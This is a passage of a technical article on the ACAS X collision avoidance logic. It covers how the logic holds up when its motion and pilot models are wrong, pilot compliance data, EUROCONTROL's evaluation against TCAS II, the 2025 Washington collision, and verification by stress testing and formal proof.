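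Lepird's method involved more people in the decision, but all of them were aviation experts. Pilots and controllers deal with the alerts and know best how disruptive a needless climb is. Passengers share the collision risk but never hear the alerts, so they might prefer a different balance between collision risk and needless alerts.

Measurement could settle part of the disagreement. Nuisance alerts may lead pilots to ignore the system or, as on parallel approaches, switch off its RAs, which would make later encounters more dangerous. The simulations don't capture this danger because the simulated pilot responds the same way however many nuisance alerts came before. If researchers measured how quickly pilots' compliance falls as these alerts accumulate, they could count the danger in NMACs, and only the remaining nuisance would be a matter of preference.

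## What happens when pilots or aircraft do not behave as the model assumes?

A logic table gives the best advisories only when aircraft and pilots behave as its model assumes. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki (2010), in *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors*, warned that an inaccurate model could leave the deployed system with weaknesses. Researchers can look for these weaknesses by computing a table from one model and testing it on encounters from another.

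### Aircraft that move differently

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos first varied the randomness of vertical motion, measured by the standard deviation of the aircraft's random accelerations. They computed a table assuming a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², then simulated aircraft with values from 0 to 15 ft/s². For each value, they ran a million encounters in which the aircraft would meet nearly head-on after about 40 seconds.

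When the aircraft flew perfectly steadily, both the new logic and TCAS II alerted in every encounter and prevented every near mid-air collision (NMAC). As the motion became more random, NMACs rose, but alerts fell at first because some aircraft drifted out of danger on their own. The new logic alerted least when the aircraft were exactly as erratic as the table assumed. Its results worsened gradually as the motion grew more erratic than that, but remained much better than those of TCAS II.

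The two researchers then kept the simulated aircraft at 8 ft/s² and varied the value assumed in the table instead. Tables built for more randomness produced more alerts and fewer NMACs, but NMACs were already close to their minimum when the assumed value was correct. Overestimating the randomness therefore mostly adds alerts, while underestimating it makes the system less safe.

Both tests used the same kind of random motion as the table, but in different amounts. A harder test used the encounter model fitted to US radar data. With an alert penalty of 0.01, the best of the new tables resulted in 875 NMACs per million encounters, compared with 11,300 for TCAS II. Both systems alerted in about 93% of encounters. This is good evidence that the safety gain doesn't depend on the exact motion model. The test provides little evidence about unnecessary alerts, because a set of encounters in which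 both systems alert so often contains hardly any ordinary traffic.

An average over a million encounters could also hide a few situations in which the logic fails badly. To look for them, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos reused the backward calculation to find the probability of an NMAC from each of the 8.7 million states. This took eight seconds, whereas simulating each state for one minute would have taken 17 years. In the slices they plotted, the dangerous region spread as the motion became more random, but the risk changed smoothly from state to state.

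### Planning for the worst of several models

Engineers who don't know how erratic real aircraft are can use robust dynamic programming. They supply several motion models, and the computer gives each advisory the highest expected cost that any of them predicts:

Jₖ(s, a) = the largest, over all models i, of [C(s, a) + Σ Tᵢ(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)]

The five-level example shows what this does to alerts. In the original model, an aircraft without an advisory stays at its level half the time. Suppose a second model has it stay 80% of the time and move up or down with probability 0.1 each. With two steps left, the expected costs are:

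| Model | Level 0: wait | Level 0: climb | Level 1: wait | Level 1: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| Steadier aircraft | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Robust | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

The original model alerts only at level 1. The steadier model alerts only at level 0, because in that model an aircraft on a collision course will probably stay on it. The robust calculation alerts at both levels, in effect assuming a steady aircraft at level 0 and an erratic one at level 1, although no single aircraft behaves both ways.

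Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used this method, with three values of randomness (4, 6 and 8 ft/s²), to compute the cautious logic described in the previous section. Its performance varied less as the simulated motion changed. On the radar-based encounters, with the same alert penalty of 0.01, NMACs fell from 875 to 295 per million and alerts rose from 93.2% to 96.3% of encounters. This is about 53 extra alerts for each NMAC prevented, fewer than the 100 that the penalty allows. However, an ordinary table with a lower alert penalty would also have alerted more and prevented more NMACs. The published comparison holds the penalty constant, not the alert rate, so it doesn't establish that the robust method is better than lowering the penalty.

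### Pilots who don't take exactly five seconds

The early tables assumed that every pilot responds to a first advisory after five seconds and to a later one after three. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011) replaced these fixed delays with random ones. Each second, a pilot who hasn't yet responded does so with probability 1/6 for a first advisory and 1/4 for a later one. The average delays are still five and three seconds, but about 60% of pilots respond to a first advisory in less than five seconds and 16% take ten or more.

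A model with random delays must also specify what pilots do between hearing a changed advisory and responding to it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two versions. In the "linear" model, pilots immediately stop following the old advisory. In the "quadratic" model, they keep following it until they respond to the new one. (The names refer to how fast the number of states grows as engineers add advisories.)

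The choice of model affects the advisories. If a pilot is descending toward an intruder below, the descent continues for a while after a reversal under the quadratic model, so its table reverses in more situations. Under the linear model, oddly, a pilot who is told to descend faster will temporarily stop following any advisory three times out of four, so its table assigns little value to strengthening.

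The researchers tested each table with each kind of pilot on half a million radar-based encounters. The middle columns show NMACs per million encounters.

| Logic | Fixed-delay pilots | Quadratic pilots | Linear pilots | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-delay table | 58 | 93 | 140 | 11.5% |
| Quadratic table | 73 | 67 | 79 | 13.0% |
| Linear table | 59 | 65 | 72 | 12.9% |
| TCAS II | 113 | 206 | 269 | 47.5% |

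Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with the fixed-delay table rose by 61% when pilots followed the quadratic model and by 142% when they followed the linear one. TCAS II, which also assumes a fixed delay, deteriorated about as much. The tables built for random delays were far less sensitive, and which of the two models they used made little difference.

This protection required alerts in an extra 1.4% of encounters. With linear pilots, the linear table gave about 200 more alerts than the fixed-delay table for each NMAC it prevented. With pilots who responded exactly on time, the extra alerts brought no measurable benefit.

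Nearly all of these simulated pilots respond eventually, and with the right strength. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos acknowledge that their models omit pilots who move against the advisory, do something else entirely or respond too gently. They also warn that the system's running estimate of whether the pilot is complying may become unstable if the pilot's behavior doesn't fit the model. EUROCONTROL later tested the finished system with pilots who don't respond at all.

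### What pilots actually do

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. It compared each aircraft's vertical rate eight seconds after a resolution advisory (RA) with the rate a pilot could have reached by reacting within five seconds and accelerating at 0.25 g.

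| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite direction | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend (270 cases) | 31% | 39% | 23% | 3% | 3% |
| Level off (759 cases) | 63% | 28% | 4% | under 1% | 5% |

Overall, pilots followed 55% of these RAs, but the result depends heavily on how responses are scored. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same data, required the full vertical rate after eight seconds. By that standard, pilots followed only 38% of RAs and flew the opposite way in 34%. Many of the "opposite" responses came from aircraft still slowing a fast climb or descent, and nearly all of them disappeared once the scoring allowed for reaction time.

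Pilots in level flight were the least likely to comply. Of 38 told to climb or descend, 2 followed the RA and 24 showed no response. Compliance also varied by operator, from 59% for airlines to 40% for business aircraft. When pilots ignored an order to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 250 ft apart vertically (9 cases), compared with 393 ft when they followed it (5 cases). The difference is in the expected direction, but the samples are tiny.

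Pilots did not react correctly to more than half of the reversals and strengthened advisories. There were only about 30 such cases, but they matter for ACAS X because it often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later, which relies on pilots responding promptly to the second advisory.

Some aircraft can't give their pilots an RA. Over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 ft in the mode that gives only traffic advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that in most of these cases the crew had selected the mode by mistake. Another 1.4% of flights had no working TCAS.

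In Kuchar and Drumm's Boston recordings, only 13% of pilots responded to a climb RA as the logic assumes. Wider monitoring of US airspace also found that compliance with climb and descend RAs fell short of the design assumptions. Londner and Moss (2017) object in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the usual pilot models treat every encounter alike. A simulation that uses the average response rate can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are less likely to respond.

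### Do pilots follow a rarer alert more reliably?

Pilots can respond poorly to an alert even when it is very rare. Drozdowski and Michalski found one RA in every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years, yet pilots followed only about half of them. This bears on one argument for removing unnecessary alerts, which is that they teach people to ignore the necessary ones (the "cry wolf" effect). If so, pilots who get fewer RAs should follow them more often.

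The European figures make it hard to believe that keeping RAs rare is enough to make pilots comply. They don't rule out a cry-wolf effect, since compliance might be even worse if RAs were common. Pilots also hear about needless alerts from colleagues, and a pilot whose only RA in a decade was needless may remember it.

*TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, reports on a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which pilots did not follow 15% of RAs. The most common reason, at 45%, was that they had the other aircraft in sight, which suggests something other than general distrust of the system. A pilot who believes the intruder is in sight may have good reason to judge the RA unnecessary, or may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Removing RAs in visual encounters would therefore raise the compliance rate even if pilots' trust in the system stayed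 the same, because it would remove cases in which they disobey.

Training also seems to affect compliance. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found full compliance in 68% of experimental runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. If pilots lack practice, making RAs rarer could worsen their responses.

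The most direct test of the cry-wolf effect in aviation involved air traffic controllers, whose computers give a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late, and aircraft did not lose separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

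That is evidence against a strong effect, but it transfers poorly to pilots. A controller watches both aircraft on radar and can check an alert at once, whereas a pilot in cloud has to take an RA largely on trust. Five facilities are also too few to detect a modest effect, and they may differ in other ways, such as traffic and experience.

The researchers' 2009 journal article on the same subject, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, notes that false alarms do cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care and systems monitoring, and that investigators have partly blamed this behaviour for some aircraft collisions. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which covers 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace, suggests that frequent false alerts might also lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound.

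Simply comparing pilots' compliance before and after the introduction of ACAS X could be misleading. In the earlier illustration, ACAS X replaces 100 alerts, 40 of them disruptive, with 41 alerts, 29 of them disruptive. If pilots followed 31% of disruptive alerts and 63% of the others, as in the European data, and never changed their habits, overall compliance would still fall from 50% to 40%, because a larger share of the remaining alerts would be disruptive. To tell whether pilots' habits had changed, researchers would have to compare responses to the same kind of RA in similar encounters.

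### A pilot whose trust never changes

ACAS X tracks the pilot's compliance within an encounter, but its pilot model takes no account of needless alerts in earlier ones. A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If pilots follow a share q of RAs and otherwise do nothing, then

risk ratio = q × r + (1 − q)

where r is the risk ratio when they comply. For TCAS II and an intruder without the system, Espindle and colleagues found r = 0.12. With 80% compliance, the overall risk ratio is 0.296, and most of that comes from the pilots who do nothing.

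Suppose a higher alert penalty would halve the number of alerts but raise r to 0.15. With compliance fixed at 80%, the risk ratio rises to 0.32, making the system less safe. If pilots respond to the less frequent alerts by following 85% of RAs, the risk ratio falls to about 0.28, making the system safer than before the change. The break-even compliance rate is about 83%, so a gain of about three percentage points is enough to offset the higher r. A simulation that holds pilot behavior fixed can't capture that gain, or a loss of compliance caused by lack of practice.

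The calculation ends when the encounter does, so adding a trust variable to the table wouldn't capture the harm from a needless alert, which comes months or years later, perhaps on another aircraft. Designers could add that harm to the alert penalty if researchers had measured it. The current penalties may already be high enough to cover it, but engineers chose them to get good simulation results, not by measuring trust.

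## Did the gains hold up in independent tests and in flight?

The developers of ACAS X measured its gains on US encounters and counted its alerts on the same recordings they had used to find its faults. Between 2020 and 2022, EUROCONTROL tested the finished airliner version, ACAS Xa, on European traffic and compared it with TCAS II version 7.1. EUROCONTROL wrote its own code for the logic and used a new simulator. Its safety simulations covered encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours.

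EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse, rather than trying to prove it was better, and conceded that such a search could never show that no faults exist. The test was only partly independent. The encounter model was adapted from Lincoln Laboratory's, and results from earlier European trials had already been used in the tracking software. But the encounters came from European radar data, whereas the engineers had tuned the logic on US recordings.

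The tested version included a correction called Change Proposal 1 (CP1), which the FAA adopted in February 2020. CP1 changed the logic that chooses advisories but not the tracking. An earlier revision of the standard had fixed problems in the first implementations, according to *ED-256 Ch. 1*, a notice from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment. EUROCONTROL doesn't explain what fault CP1 corrected, so its figures describe the corrected system as a whole.

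| Measure | TCAS II | ACAS Xa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters, pilots comply | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% | −24% to −16% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the RA | 3.9% | 2.1% | −47% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft, pilots comply | 0.36% | 0.40% to 0.46% | +12% to +30% |
| RAs in 12 million recorded flight hours | 1,624 | 638 | −60% |
| Very close encounters with a corrective RA | 97% | 85% | |
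| RAs without a timely TA, intruder unequipped | 71 | 104 | +46% |
| Deviations of more than 300 ft, intruder unequipped | 71 | 99 | +39% |

Where the table gives a range for ACAS Xa, the better figure applies when the intruder broadcasts its satellite-derived position (ADS-B Out), and the worse figure applies when it doesn't.

### Where the safety gain came from

Without any collision avoidance system, the simulated traffic would have produced 3,835 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), about 2,280 of them between two equipped aircraft. When both pilots complied, either system reduced those 2,280 to about 4, and EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference between the two systems.

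So almost all of the 16 to 24% gain came from encounters with an unequipped intruder. A risk ratio of 4.9% means about 188 NMACs with TCAS II. Subtracting the 4 leaves 184 out of roughly 1,555, or about 12%, the same figure Espindle and colleagues found for unequipped intruders in US airspace. The same calculation gives 9 to 10% for ACAS Xa.

When both aircraft have a system but one pilot ignores the RA, the risk ratio rises from under 0.2% to 3.9% with TCAS II and to 2.1% with ACAS Xa. The pilot's response therefore affects the risk far more than the choice of system does. If one pilot ignored the RA in a tenth of these encounters, and the risk ratio were 0.2% in the rest, the average would be 0.57% with TCAS II and 0.39% with ACAS Xa, about a third lower. European pilots correctly followed only about half of their RAs, so ACAS Xa's lower risk when one pilot ignores the RA is probably the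 most valuable result in the study.

### Silence at close range

The European criterion requires a corrective RA in at least 95% of very close encounters, so at most 4 of the 86 in the recordings could lack one. TCAS II failed to issue a corrective RA in 2 of them, and ACAS Xa failed to issue one in 13.

EUROCONTROL accepted the missing RAs partly because the aircraft were converging very slowly in every such case. The safety simulations also showed no harm. Any collisions that happened because no RA was issued would have counted as unresolved NMACs, and the unresolved risk was 17 to 27% lower than with TCAS II. EUROCONTROL also considered the missing RAs inseparable from the lower alert rate. That fits the way the logic works, because waiting adds little risk when the situation changes slowly and the system can reassess it every second. TCAS II, by contrast, can alert at close range even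 if the aircraft are hardly converging. Working groups from the American and European standards bodies agreed to accept the missing RAs in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk.

The risk argument is good but incomplete. The simulated risk is an average over all encounters, so gains elsewhere could hide a small increase among slowly converging aircraft. The criterion was also meant to avoid silence in encounters where pilots would want a corrective RA. A pilot who sees an airliner half a mile away and hears nothing may conclude that the system has failed, even if the silence was correct. To address this, EUROCONTROL recommended training material explaining that some very close encounters will not produce an RA.

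Doubts about the criterion had come up earlier. In an early European analysis, ACAS Xa gave no RA in 8 of 100 very close encounters, while TCAS II gave one in all of them. According to the minutes of a December 2019 meeting, published by the US standards body RTCA (2020), a European co-chairman wondered how this had become a top-priority measure and suggested reviewing it. The review may well have been sensible, since an alert in a close encounter isn't necessarily useful. But a criterion is a weaker test if people reconsider it after seeing the system fail to meet it.

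### A crossing that goes wrong

Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS II when both aircraft were equipped and both pilots complied. EUROCONTROL traced this to vertical chases, in which one aircraft follows another up or down. ACAS Xa sometimes issued level-off advisories that required the two aircraft to cross altitudes. For example, if both are descending and the lower one levels off, the upper one must pass through the lower one's altitude before they meet. If the upper one does so late or slows its descent, the advisory has brought them closer together.

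The estimated risk in this altitude band, for equipped and unequipped intruders combined, was 39% higher than with TCAS II when sensor noise was at the maximum the standard allows and intruders had no ADS-B Out. The confidence was 94%, just short of EUROCONTROL's 95% standard. Actual noise may be lower, and without noise this combined measure showed no significant difference. The recordings also contained level-off advisories of this kind that reduced vertical separation, but none caused an NMAC.

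EUROCONTROL argued that ACAS Xa's better performance when pilots don't follow RAs makes up for the loss. For two equipped aircraft in this band, its risk ratio is at most 0.1 percentage points higher when both pilots comply. When one doesn't, it is 1.8 points lower, so ACAS Xa has the lower overall risk if more than about one pilot in 18 ignores the RA. In the European radar study described in the previous section, roughly one RA in 11 produced no response, which supports the argument. However, the 1.8 points are an average over all altitudes, and the gain in this band could be smaller. EUROCONTROL itself recommended looking for ways to improve the logic there.

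### Less warning before the warning

In recorded encounters with unequipped intruders, 104 ACAS Xa RAs came without at least 5 seconds' warning from a TA, compared with 71 for TCAS II. ACAS Xa issued half as many RAs in total, so the share without that warning nearly tripled.

The result was better when both aircraft were equipped. In this group, 66 ACAS Xa RAs came without a TA or less than 6 seconds after one, compared with 187 for TCAS II. But even in this group, RAs with no TA became 57% more common. The timing of TAs may have improved less consistently because the optimised table covers only RAs.

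In the recordings, ACAS Xa also reversed its advisories against unequipped intruders about twice as often as TCAS II did. Reversals between equipped aircraft appeared to fall, but there were too few to be sure. In EUROCONTROL's larger set of modelled encounters, total reversals fell by 12%.

The increase in deviations of more than 300 ft could matter if an aircraft leaves its assigned altitude and approaches a third aircraft. EUROCONTROL expected this to cause less than one additional RA in 12 million flight hours, because fewer than 1% of RAs involve several intruders. It did not simulate encounters with more than two aircraft in European traffic and relied on the US results for those encounters.

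### Is it 60% or 45%?

The 60% reduction in alerts comes from recorded encounters. In encounters generated by the model of ordinary European traffic, the reduction was about 45%.

The recordings may make ACAS Xa look better than it is because they include the manoeuvres that pilots made in response to TCAS II. In a replay, TCAS II alerts at the same moment as before. ACAS Xa tends to wait longer, and by then the recorded aircraft may already be moving out of danger because of the original RA, so ACAS Xa issues no alert and appears to have avoided an unnecessary one. The RTCA minutes describe this bias and add that the opposite error is very rare. The European team estimated that the bias was smaller than the expected benefit, so it could account for only part of the reduction.

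The 45% figure should be less biased, because EUROCONTROL removed the effects of reported RAs before building its model. But the model showed a fall in large vertical deviations where the recordings showed a rise, and EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings more when the two showed opposite trends. The safest estimate is that ACAS Xa would eliminate roughly half of European RAs.

The recordings do pass one simple check, since the simulated TCAS II gave one RA in about 7,400 flight hours, close to the one in 6,567 that Drozdowski and Michalski found in real traffic. ACAS Xa gave one in about 18,800. With ACAS Xa, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get an RA about every 27 years instead of every 11.

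### Europe and the United States

The developers' 2013 results showed a 59% lower risk ratio, compared with 16 to 24% lower in Europe. The 2013 results came from an earlier version of the logic, which engineers later changed, partly to handle altimeter errors. EUROCONTROL included such errors in its risk estimates. The traffic was also different, and the logic had been tuned on US encounters.

Differences between the simulators are a less likely explanation. According to the same RTCA minutes, EUROCONTROL's results were comparable with the FAA's when EUROCONTROL used an older European encounter model based on 2007 data. Both organizations also found that ACAS Xa was more than three times as safe as TCAS II in encounters like the one at Überlingen. Researchers would have to run the same version on both sets of encounters to separate the effects of the version from those of the traffic.

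The alert figures agree better. The developers reported a reduction of 50 to 59% in their main US recordings, and 30 to 39% for most versions on a wider set that included parallel approaches and military traffic. The European reduction was at least as large, probably because of level-offs. In about half of the recorded European encounters between equipped aircraft, at least one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 ft from the other, and RAs in these situations fell by 86%. Level-offs account for a smaller share of RAs in the US, where most come from aircraft 500 ft apart.

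The developers had found that ACAS X issued 6% more strengthened advisories than TCAS II, but in Europe EUROCONTROL found 84% fewer when both aircraft were equipped and about 65% fewer when the intruder was unequipped. Later tuning may explain the difference. The reduction is welcome because European pilots often responded incorrectly to such advisories.

### What happens when everything gets a little worse

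EUROCONTROL's simulated pilots either responded exactly as the standard assumes or didn't respond at all. *A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, varied the conditions more gradually. Van Beek designed encounters with different altitudes, speeds and angles, then ran each 10,000 times with random sensor errors and pilot responses. Both aircraft in an encounter always carried the same system.

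ACAS Xa generally had a lower probability of a near mid-air collision than TCAS II and left more vertical separation. The angle at which the aircraft met hardly affected ACAS Xa's results but did affect those of TCAS II. Climbs and descents had opposite effects on the two systems. If one aircraft levelled off before they met, for example, TCAS II did worse when that aircraft had been climbing, and ACAS Xa did worse when it had been descending.

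Van Beek then worsened one condition at a time, for instance by halving the probability that a pilot responds or doubling the delay. Both systems were most sensitive to the probability of a response to the first RA, the average delay before the pilot acts, and the altimeter error. Doubling one of these parameters roughly doubled ACAS Xa's NMAC probability, while TCAS II's generally changed less.

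A larger relative increase doesn't necessarily make ACAS Xa less safe in bad conditions. In a hypothetical example where the NMAC probability rises from 1% to 2% with ACAS Xa and from 3% to 4.5% with TCAS II, ACAS Xa has the larger relative increase but is still safer. But the larger increase does make a safety estimate for ACAS Xa depend more heavily on the accuracy of the pilot model.

Differences in method may explain why the thesis seems to contradict EUROCONTROL's finding that ACAS Xa had its biggest advantage when a pilot ignored the RA. Van Beek chose the encounters by hand, without weighting them by how often they occur, and changed the pilots' behaviour in a different way. Van Beek also used a later version of EUROCONTROL's simulator, so the thesis wouldn't reveal an error that both versions share.

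### From simulation to the cockpit

Flight tests of ACAS X included 279 scripted encounters, in which crews flew prearranged paths toward each other. After a nine-month evaluation with line pilots, who fly ordinary airline services, engineers changed the traffic advisory logic and the tracking in response to what they learned.

Such tests can show whether the equipment tracks real aircraft properly and whether its alerts make sense to a crew, but they can't confirm the gains found in simulation. Even if all 279 encounters had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is too much uncertainty to distinguish a risk ratio of 4.9% from one of 3.7%. Scripted encounters also can't be used to measure how often alerts occur in normal traffic, because the script determines how often aircraft meet. A nine-month evaluation is closer to normal flying, but at one RA in about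 18,800 flight hours, an aircraft that flew 10 hours every day for nine months would have about a 14% chance of receiving at least one.

Tracking is the part that most needs testing in flight. According to EUROCONTROL, simulations tested the choice of advisories over the equivalent of billions of flight hours, while tests of tracking, often in flight trials, covered tens of thousands. Two recent faults in TCAS II equipment concerned tracking and the use of position broadcasts. Although manufacturers had validated the equipment carefully, the faults took more than a year to detect and correct. EUROCONTROL therefore recommended accepting ACAS Xa for European operations but monitoring it throughout its service life.

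### Permitted, but is anyone using it?

Maggard (2023) reports in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, that as of September 2023 nobody had applied for certification under the FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa, published more than three years earlier. US airlines may use either ACAS Xa or TCAS II version 7.1 to meet the requirement for a collision avoidance system. The FAA stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, which should gradually push manufacturers toward ACAS Xa, but airlines can keep the TCAS II units they have.

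In 2023, European rules still required TCAS II version 7.1, and regulators were working on an amendment to allow ACAS Xa. According to RTCA (2023), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had asked the standards bodies a year earlier for a revised standard that the new rule could cite. Internationally, *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), makes ACAS Xa an additional way to meet the existing requirement. In late 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system.

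As of December 2026, there appear to be no public figures on how many airliners carry ACAS Xa and no published alert data from airline service, so the predicted reduction in alerts remains a simulation result. Service data would also give the first chance to check whether pilots follow alerts more reliably when they are rarer, which a simulation with a fixed pilot model cannot test.

### The collision near Washington

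On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The jet's TCAS gave its crew a TA about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no RA because both aircraft were about 300 ft above the ground, and TCAS suppresses RAs at low altitudes, where an order to descend could be fatal.

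Replacing TCAS II with ACAS Xa wouldn't by itself have changed this. The 2013 version of ACAS X assigns an infinite penalty to any advisory below about 1,000 ft, so it would not have issued one however likely a collision was. People added this limit to the optimised table as a rule, and reconsidering it would mean weighing the risk of collisions near airports against the danger of manoeuvring close to the ground.

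The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and named collision avoidance technology among the causes, along with airspace design, air traffic control procedures and safety oversight. One of its 50 recommendations concerns ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts and can alert the crew. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, reports that in the NTSB's simulations this equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The NTSB wants to require it wherever aircraft must already broadcast their position, but Ryan also reports that by mid-September 2026 the FAA hadn't indicated whether it would pursue a rule.

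The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025 and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026, but the two chambers began their August recess without agreeing on a final bill. The NTSB had objected to the original House bill partly because it didn't require ADS-B In.

In November 2026, a committee that studied the accident for Congress called for more effective collision avoidance systems for helicopters and larger aeroplanes. Existing systems are limited at low altitudes, and many helicopters have none that can recommend a manoeuvre, according to the National Academies' summary of the committee's findings, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that Wesley Olson of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a co-author of the 2011 study of TCAS II alerts, said at the committee's presentation that there were gaps that night in route design,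 separation by controllers or pilots, and collision avoidance.

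## Can the table, or a neural network that imitates it, be verified?

An engineer can read a TCAS II rule, even if its side effects are hard to foresee, but the ACAS X table is too large for anyone to read. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that one prototype covered 648 billion combinations of altitude, speed, range, angle and previous advisory. At one per second, reading them would take about 20,000 years. It wouldn't help much anyway, because an expected cost of 0.013 is right or wrong only relative to the model and penalties that produced it.

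People therefore review the model and the penalties, and use computers to examine the resulting behaviour. They mostly use random simulation, which seldom reaches the rarest failures and can't rule any out. Researchers have also searched directly for those failures and tried to prove that some of them can't happen.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The learner controlled the random part of the simulation, mainly how the pilots turned, climbed and descended when no advisory was active. It had no access to the inner workings of ACAS X, which the FAA had supplied as a compiled program. Its reward for a simulated encounter was

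reward = (a bonus for an NMAC, or minus the miss distance if there was none) + Σ log(probability of each random event)

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely path that ends in an NMAC gets the highest reward. For example, three events with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.001, while two events with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001 have a joint probability of 0.00025. If both paths end in an NMAC, the first gets the higher reward. The miss distance guides the search before it finds an NMAC, because a close pass gets a higher reward than a wide one.

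The learner explores a tree of possible encounters and spends more time on the branches that have scored well. To return to a branch, it replays the random seeds, the numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator.

The search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. These aren't failure rates, because the starting situations already made an NMAC likely and the search then selected the most harmful chance events it could find. Random simulation of the two-aircraft situations found no NMACs in the same computing time on a laptop.

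The failures occurred even though the simulated sensors were perfect and the pilots obeyed after the standard delays. In several, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot followed a "climb" advisory from below the intruder. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived toward the other just before they passed. ACAS X could guard against these sudden maneuvers by alerting earlier whenever aircraft pass above or below each other, but this would bring back many of the alerts it was designed to remove.

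The search also found a coordination fault in encounters between three aircraft. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, so one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while they go around it. But in some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same advisory, so they gained no separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, which also affects TCAS. Checking the table alone could not have revealed it, because the table handles one intruder at a time.

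Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side and rewarded the learner when only one of them failed. For each of 2,700 starting situations, they kept the ten best paths. In 28 of these paths, from 10 situations, an NMAC occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS II. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths, from 22 situations, where an NMAC occurred with TCAS II but not with ACAS X. The comparison favours ACAS X, but only weakly, because the counts also depend on how well the search worked against each system.

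Several of the failures specific to ACAS X involved an aircraft climbing or descending very fast, and in some of these cases TCAS II prevented the NMAC by alerting earlier. At high vertical rates, waiting longer to avoid unnecessary alerts can use up the time the pilot needs to respond.

### Proving when an advisory is safe

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out where an intruder could be without any risk of a near mid-air collision, provided the pilot complies. They then proved the result with KeYmaera X, which checks mathematical proofs about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion.

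Take an aircraft in level flight whose pilot is told to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) or more. The gentlest response that still complies accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². Once the aircraft has reached the advised rate, t seconds after the pilot starts to respond, it has gained at least

height = 25t − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 ft

If the intruder is level at the same altitude, this height must exceed 100 ft by the time the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. Reaching 100 ft takes 5.6 seconds, or 10.6 if the pilot first flies level for five seconds. There is no such guarantee for an intruder well above, because the advisory sets no upper limit on the climb rate and a pilot who climbs faster than advised might reach the intruder's altitude.

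Many reasonable advisories would fail this test. For example, "Do not climb" may be enough for now if the system can order a descent later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also verified "safeable" regions, where strengthening or reversing the advisory later can still prevent an NMAC.

The proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical rate, and that the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. Jeannin and colleagues then compared the proved regions with the prototype's advice in all 648 billion states, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another advisory would have passed. They found counterexamples, and the test that allows for later corrections revealed behaviour they hadn't expected.

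A counterexample isn't necessarily dangerous. The regions are drawn conservatively, so some advisories outside them are also safe. The table is also designed to allow small risks in order to alert less, whereas in a proof a one-in-a-billion collision counts the same as any other. Finding no counterexamples wouldn't have proved the table safe either, because the comparison covered only grid points and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft. Real aircraft fly between grid points, and their sensors are imprecise.

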